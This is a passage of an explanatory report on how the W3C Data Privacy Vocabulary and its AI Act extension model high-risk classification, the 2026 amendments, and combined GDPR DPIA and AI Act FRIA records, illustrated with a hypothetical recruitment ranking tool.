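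The extension doesn't yet contain patterns of its own. Golpayegani lists them as future work. Each Annex III clause would have a description of its purpose, data and other features that SHACL could check. For now, the person writing the record has to choose `HighRiskAISystem-AnnexIII-4-a`, and software can find only the records where someone has done so.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) gives four situations in which this can apply:

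- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

None of these applies if the system profiles people. Our ranking tool profiles applicants by using their data to predict how they will perform at work, so it stays high-risk. A simpler program that only copied details from CVs into a standard form might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. The provider would then have to document its reasoning before selling the program, and register the program in an EU database.

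The extension covers only the outcome of this process. The provider can record `RiskLevelNotHigh` and an assessment, but the published lists have no term for Article 6(3) or for any of the four situations. An auditor searching for exempt systems couldn't distinguish them from systems that were never in Annex III. This omission seems important because exempt systems are the ones providers have the most scope to misclassify.

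The five questions don't determine whether a system is high-risk either. The CV-copying program could match point 4(a) as "job application analysis", and the rule would flag it despite the exemption. The rule for 4(a) also accepts any capability, so it doesn't test for profiling, which rules out the exemption. Golpayegani describes Article 6(3) in the thesis and says only that a system that matches is "likely" to be high-risk.

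A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a recruiter approve the ranking. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's reasoning that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or area of use. This fits the five questions, none of which is about human involvement. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives a system that decides whether someone gets a job as an example of high risk. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and are not binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, but they are the best available indication of how authorities will read the law.

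### How much of the Act the extension covers

Version 2.3 includes a table that goes through the Act article by article. These are some of its main entries, slightly condensed:

| Articles | Subject | Coverage in version 2.3 | Future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Definitions | "Covered fully" | None |
| 5 and 6 | Prohibited and high-risk systems | Terms for the systems | Terms for the criteria |
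| 9, 10 and 12–15 | Risk management, data, records, transparency, oversight and accuracy | Terms spread over several extensions | More terms and guidance |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Terms for documents | More terms and a specification |
| 27 | FRIA | Terms spread over several extensions | More terms and a specification |
| 51–55 | General-purpose AI models | Terms spread over several extensions | More terms and guidance |
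| 57–112 | Procedural matters | Out of scope | None |

The table is more useful for showing where to look than for measuring completeness. For data governance, for example, it lists the DPV core and three extensions but doesn't show which of the Act's data requirements they can express. It also has no row for Article 2, which determines whether the Act applies to a system. The last row slightly understates the coverage, because the extension has terms for regulatory sandboxes and post-market monitoring. The Act regulates these in Articles 57 and 72, but the extension includes them because Article 3 defines them.

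The general approach dates from November 2025, when Golpayegani said at a meeting on the 19th that she was mapping the Act's articles to the DPV and would propose new terms from the results. W3C DPVCG also records a discussion of how detailed a similar table for the GDPR should be. Pandit preferred broad coverage, so that people could see whether a topic had any relevant terms, because the group could add terms endlessly.

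At the same meeting, Golpayegani called for links from the AI Act material to harmonised standards, the official European standards that spell out the Act's requirements. She also asked whether ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment, would be in scope. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the software firm could link its record to the standard it followed, an auditor would have something more specific to check than the label `AIActCompliant`. Version 2.3 has a term for common specifications, the Commission's fallback where standards are missing, but its lists include none for harmonised standards.

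In their 2023 work, Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed the AI standards ISO was developing and found a lack of certifiable standards to help providers demonstrate compliance. They named technical documentation and record keeping among the areas that needed standards. The extension still lists machine-readable technical documentation as future work.

### The 2026 amendments

Pandit told the same November meeting that the Commission had that day proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act changes became law the following summer, after the release of version 2.3 in February 2026. Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted a compromise text on 16 June. The resulting regulation took effect on 27 July, and EUR-Lex lists it as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

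The largest change for the ranking tool is a delay. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment among the delayed Annex III uses, so recruitment tools remain in the high-risk category.

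The risk labels from version 2.3 happen to suit this change. `RiskLevelHigh-A6-1` and `RiskLevelHigh-A6-2` separate the two groups, so a program can use them to look up the right deadline. The extension's terms don't include the dates on which duties begin, so the program has to get those from elsewhere.

The amendments also add two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Version 2.3 has terms for only the original eight prohibitions. A firm whose system falls under one of the new prohibitions can still use the general `RiskLevelProhibited`, but has no term for the specific clause.

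*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the machinery regulation has also moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For products in Section B, the Act leaves most requirements to the law on the product. The DPV's machinery term, `HighRiskAISystem-AnnexI-1`, doesn't specify a section and still cites a machinery directive from 2006. A manufacturer could correctly label an AI safety component for a factory press as high-risk under Article 6(1), but a program that used this label to assign the full set of AI Act duties would now be wrong.

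The W3C DPVCG tentatively scheduled version 2.4 for July 2026, the month the amendments took effect. Anyone using the 2.3 terms for machinery or prohibited systems should first check them against the amended Act.

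## Using one record for the GDPR and the AI Act

The record of the ranking tool so far covers only the AI Act. Suppose the employer is a city council, which would generally need both a DPIA and a FRIA. It could add the GDPR facts like this:

```
ex:Screening a dpv:Process ;
    dpv:hasPurpose ex:RankApplicants ;
    dpv:isImplementedUsingTechnology ex:RankingTool ;
    dpv:hasPersonalData ex:CVData ;
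    dpv:hasDataSubject ex:JobApplicants ;
    dpv:hasDataController ex:Employer ;
    dpv:hasLegalBasis eu-gdpr:A6-1-b ;
    dpv:hasAssessment ex:CouncilDPIA , ex:CouncilFRIA ;
    dpv:hasRisk ex:BiasedRanking .
```

ex:CouncilDPIA a dpv:DPIA .
ex:CouncilFRIA a eu-aiact:FRIA .
```

These facts describe the council's screening process rather than the tool, because the software firm may sell the same tool to employers that collect other data or rely on another legal basis. The council relies on Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, which allows processing necessary for steps a person requests before entering into a contract. Whether ranking is necessary for a job application is arguable, and the DPV can only record the council's answer.

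About half of the combined record serves both laws:

| Statement | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Job applicants | As data subjects | As people subject to the system |
| Risks and controls | Yes | Yes |
| Legal basis | Yes | No |
| Controller | Yes | No |
| Provider and deployer | No | Yes |
| High-risk clause and level | No | Yes |

Pandit and Rintamäki (2025) compared the two assessments more fully in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*. They listed 18 kinds of information for a DPIA and grouped the information for a FRIA under six headings. Both assessments need information on the purposes, the data and its quality, the people affected, any profiling, and the protective measures. Only the FRIA needs details such as the system's user interface, its origin, and the changes its provider plans. Some of these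 can also matter for a DPIA, for example if the firm trained the system on personal data.

Pandit and Rintamäki's FRIA list is probably longer than the council needs. Article 27 is brief, so they added details from the articles on data governance and technical documentation, which mainly bind providers.

### Keeping the roles apart

The council appears twice in the combined record, as the tool's deployer and as the controller of the screening process. A program shouldn't infer one role from the other. Suppose the council hires a recruitment agency to screen applicants on its instructions. The council would probably still be the controller, but the agency might be the deployer if it is the one using the tool.

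The record also needs two roles for people, data subject and AI subject. A referee named in a CV is a data subject, but the tool doesn't rank referees. A system can also affect people without processing any data about them. Rintamäki and Pandit (2025) ran into this problem in *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*. The DPV already had a useful list of data subjects, such as minors and tourists, but its definition covered only people whose data someone processes. They suggested either widening that definition or putting a general "human subject" above both data subjects and AIRO's AI subjects. Either change would avoid duplicating the list.

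### One risk for two assessments

The council can record the risk of biased ranking once and use it in both assessments:

```
ex:BiasedRanking a dpv:Risk ;
    risk:hasRiskSource ex:SkewedHiringData ;
    dpv:hasConsequence ex:WomenNotInterviewed ;
    dpv:hasImpact ex:UnequalTreatment ;
    dpv:hasLikelihood risk:ModerateLikelihood ;
    dpv:hasSeverity risk:HighSeverity .

ex:UnequalTreatment a risk:ImpactToRights ;
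    dpv:hasImpactOn eu-rights:A21-NonDiscrimination .

ex:RejectionReview a dpv:HumanInvolvementForOversight ;
    risk:mitigates ex:WomenNotInterviewed .
```

The source, consequence and control come from the earlier hiring example, and the likelihood and severity are invented. The impact refers to Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination. Under European guidance, a DPIA should cover each risk's sources, likelihood, severity and impact on people's rights, so the council's data protection officer can use nearly all of this information. The FRIA must cover the risk of harm, the people it may affect, the human oversight and the measures to take if the harm occurs.

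Separating the consequence from the impact is especially useful here because a consequence may concern only the organisation. An assessor who considered only the consequence might conclude that the council was merely missing good candidates. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the distinction as an answer to a criticism that ISO's risk standards focus on an organisation's objectives and miss the Act's concern with health, safety and rights.

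However, a single severity value may not suit both assessments. One woman who misses an interview suffers a limited harm, but a tool that routinely ranks women too low does more serious harm to women as a group. Article 27 explicitly covers groups, so the council could record two impacts with different severities. Rintamäki and Pandit also wanted ready-made terms for an impact on each Charter right, and even for each ground of discrimination, such as sex or race.

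### What Article 27(4) allows

As adopted in 2024, Article 27(4) provides that if a DPIA already meets any of the FRIA obligations, the FRIA "shall complement that DPIA". The Act doesn't specify how. On Pandit and Rintamäki's two readings, the council could either finish its DPIA and use it as the starting point for the FRIA, or carry out both together. The words "already met" fit the first reading better, but nothing in the article seems to rule out the second, and doing both together would save the council from describing the tool twice. Article 27(2) also lets a deployer rely on earlier FRIAs or on assessments by the provider.

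Under either reading, a DPIA and a FRIA differ. A DPIA must assess necessity and proportionality. The FRIA article doesn't mention this test, although Pandit and Rintamäki think a FRIA should include it too. The FRIA must also cover how long and how often the council will use the tool, and how people can complain. The council consults the data protection authority if its DPIA shows a high risk that it can't reduce, but it normally has to notify the market surveillance authority of its FRIA results whatever the level of risk.

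The council could fill in every item above without doing the hardest part, which is deciding whether the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that Article 27's list of required information addresses the impact on rights only indirectly.

It may also be unclear which department should do the work. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), six of 16 privacy professionals described difficulties with FRIAs. One worried about "invading some other team's scope". Another thought the approach used for data protection risks would work for other rights too. Shared terms help teams that have agreed to cooperate, but they don't determine which team is in charge.

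Different national forms could be another obstacle. ADAPT Centre (2025), in a submission on implementing the Act, noted that data protection authorities already accept different DPIA formats and warned that similar variation for FRIAs would make it harder to deploy AI products across the EU. The Act requires the AI Office, the EU body that oversees its implementation, to produce a template questionnaire, which could limit the problem.

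### How often both laws apply

*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, by Tytti Rintamäki of the ADAPT Centre, Golpayegani and colleagues, examines how often the Act's high-risk uses also need a DPIA. The five researchers collected the conditions that trigger a DPIA from the GDPR, EU guidance and the official lists of 30 countries. They broke each condition down into concepts such as purpose, type of data and the people affected, an approach that builds on Golpayegani's analysis of Annex III. They then compared the conditions with the 25 uses in Annex III. They don't state who did which part.

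They judged that 23 of the 25 uses clearly involve personal data. The exceptions were critical infrastructure and one use in the administration of justice, where it depends on the system. Because many uses need a DPIA only in some circumstances, the researchers added 36 more specific cases, such as critical infrastructure with smart meters. This gave 61 cases in total:

| Is a DPIA required? | Cases |
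|---|---:|
| Always | 21 |
| Under certain conditions | 38 |
| No | 2 |

The middle row partly reflects differences between countries. Poland has 31 conditions that trigger a DPIA, while Malta and Sweden have 15 each. Only five countries list the use of AI itself as a condition. The ranking tool's record therefore also needs to include the country so that a program can tell whether a DPIA is required.

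The finding of a large overlap is convincing, because most Annex III uses are about judging or identifying people. The exact numbers are less certain. The study was still awaiting publication, and it gives the number of distinct DPIA conditions as 94 in one place and 100 in another, while its table runs to 106. Pandit and Rintamäki reach a different result for the original 25 uses, finding a DPIA necessary in 22 and possibly required in the other three.

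The European Commission's November 2025 proposal could simplify the GDPR side by replacing the national lists with a single EU list and introducing a common DPIA template. The regulation that took effect in July 2026 amended the AI Act but not the GDPR, so the national lists remained in place. According to *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the wider reform is expected to change both.

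### Modelling the FRIA itself

The DPV had a term for a FRIA but few terms for the steps involved. Rintamäki and Pandit designed terms for these steps. Golpayegani was not a co-author, but their work used AIRO's concept of an AI subject. The terms cover whether a FRIA is necessary, what goes into it, its outcome and whether the deployer has notified the authority.

For example, the council could record one of four outcomes: the risk is unacceptable, too much risk remains, the remaining risk is acceptable, or the council has dealt with all the risks. It could also link its finished DPIA to the FRIA as an input, using the existing relation `dpv:hasData`. A program could then find every FRIA that relied on a particular DPIA, which would help if the council later corrected that DPIA.

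The work was a proposal, with placeholder web addresses for the new terms. Rintamäki and Pandit planned to add the terms to the DPV, build a prototype questionnaire and test it with organisations and authorities. Version 2.3 of the DPV still lists a FRIA specification as future work.

### AI Cards

A council officer is unlikely to want to read RDF. AI Cards, which Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, designed with researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the main facts on a one-page visual summary with a machine-readable version behind it. Golpayegani had earlier identified 50 pieces of information that the Act's technical documentation requires, and Isabelle Hupont's team had identified 20. The card condenses this kind of detail into nine sections:

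1. General information
2. Intended use
3. Key components
4. Data processing
5. Human involvement
6. Risk profile
7. Quality
8. Planned changes
9. Regulations and certification

The data section connects the card to the GDPR by showing whether the system processes personal data and whether anyone has carried out a DPIA. The human involvement section shows whether people know about the system and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output. An applicant ranked by the tool could quickly see whether there was any way to contest a low ranking. The machine-readable version uses AIRO, with DPV terms for personal data.

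The designers made a card for Proctify, a fictional system that watches students for suspicious behaviour during online exams. They then surveyed 23 master's students in data protection and law at Dublin City University, where Pandit worked at the time. About 30% of the students also held notable positions in public bodies, companies or charities.

AI Cards scored 66.3 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which about 68 is usually considered average. The students found the format consistent and well integrated, but tended to think users would need technical help. Some wanted more information on GDPR compliance, including how long the organisation keeps the data.

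This is modest evidence, because the students had just attended a presentation about the cards and were asked how useful they expected the cards to be. The survey didn't measure whether anyone could fill in a card correctly or find a problem with one. The designers said a second evaluation, with policymakers and industry, was under way.

In 2025, the DPVCG decided that representing AI Cards in the DPV was within its scope. W3C's *DPVCG Meeting 13 MAY 2026* (2026) lists related proposals for version 2.4, including terms for model cards and datasheets, which are common formats for documenting AI models and datasets. Others cover quality assessments, which Golpayegani's university was working on, and transparency about the use of AI. Several of these proposals still needed concrete terms two months before the tentative July release. It isn't clear whether version 2.4 has come out since.

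### Who uses the vocabularies

The best evidence on adoption comes from a 2026 paper by Golpayegani and her colleagues themselves. They examined works that cited their AIRO paper or the 2023 paper on high-risk systems, using citations of the 2023 paper to measure interest in VAIR. They report 121 citing works, 63 for the AIRO paper and 58 for the 2023 paper. Ten works cite both, so the number of separate works seems to be 111.

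Most of these only mention the vocabularies. The researchers counted 22 works that reuse AIRO and eight that reuse VAIR, including some that use only the lists of concepts and not the machine-readable files. They excluded papers with Golpayegani as first author but kept those by her co-authors, so the counts include some reuse from within the group.

IBM Research, which had no part in designing AIRO, has made the most substantial outside use of it. It built on the vocabulary in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks, and in later work. In a series of papers, researchers at Nokia Bell Labs used the five questions for identifying high-risk systems, and checked them with AI practitioners and compliance experts while designing an impact assessment report. They also put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for language models that analysed AI incidents. This use supports Golpayegani's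 analysis of the Act more than it supports keeping records in RDF, because a prompt needs only the definitions.

Golpayegani and colleagues found only two works that reuse AIRO through the DPV: Rintamäki and Pandit's FRIA model, which comes from within the group, and a risk taxonomy from Eticas, which audits AI systems. The merger was less than two years old at the time, so it was too early to judge it by reuse. Still, the case for a single vocabulary covering both laws is based mostly on its design rather than on evidence of use.

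The DPV's older privacy terms have a longer record of use. W3C's *Adoption of DPVCG*, a list that group members maintain, names one company with a product that uses the DPV. The company, Signatu, sells GDPR compliance software and employs Georg Krog, a regular member of the group. The list also includes EU research projects with partners such as Deutsche Telekom and Volkswagen. In one project, companies tried writing their privacy policies with a DPV-based system. That was a real trial, but taking part in a research project doesn't show that a company uses the vocabulary in its daily work. None of the listed uses involves the AI terms.

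There is therefore good evidence that researchers can build tools with AIRO, and some evidence that a business can sell software based on the DPV. There is no public example of an organisation using one DPV record to carry out both a DPIA and a FRIA in practice.

### Objections and the group's replies

The most practical objection is that newcomers can't tell where to start. The council's record alone uses terms from the core, the technology, AI and RISK extensions, two legal extensions and the list of EU rights, and it still needs AIRO for some relations.

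The group discussed this on 29 October 2025. According to W3C DPVCG, Golpayegani had suggested showing users which extensions are relevant for a given use, perhaps with a tutorial. Someone writing a DPIA, for example, would see a short list of the parts they need. Pandit supported the idea and said that tutorials, which take a reader through each step, differ from topic guides and technical specifications. Esteves pointed out that many users didn't know about the DPV's search page. The group agreed to simplify the main page, add a link to the search page and adopt a new overview of all the parts.

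These changes address the right problem, but the most useful guidance for the council didn't yet exist. Pandit's *Guide for using DPV for GDPR's DPIA* describes its intended scope and is marked as a work in progress, but it has no instructions for writing a DPIA.

For people who only want to describe AI risks, Golpayegani and colleagues still recommend AIRO and VAIR as separate vocabularies because their narrower scope makes them simpler to reuse. This advice is sensible for a developer like IBM, but it could slow the move to the DPV, and a record written in AIRO alone has no terms for a controller.

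A second objection is that volunteers decide what each legal term means, and a mistake can spread to every record that uses the term. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on interpretation may limit the use of AIRO and VAIR. They reply that anyone can adapt the open vocabularies and that experts in the DPVCG reviewed the terms before accepting them. The review changed many terms, but several of the reviewers had also written them, so it doesn't replace a check by outside lawyers or a regulator. The promised European standards might have settled some questions, but the full set was still missing after its deadline.

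The group lacks official status and hopes to change that. At the October meeting, Pandit said he wanted a W3C working group in 2026. Unlike a community group, a working group can produce W3C standards. The group agreed to write a charter as a first step. A W3C standard would still be voluntary, but it would give cautious organisations more confidence that the terms will last.
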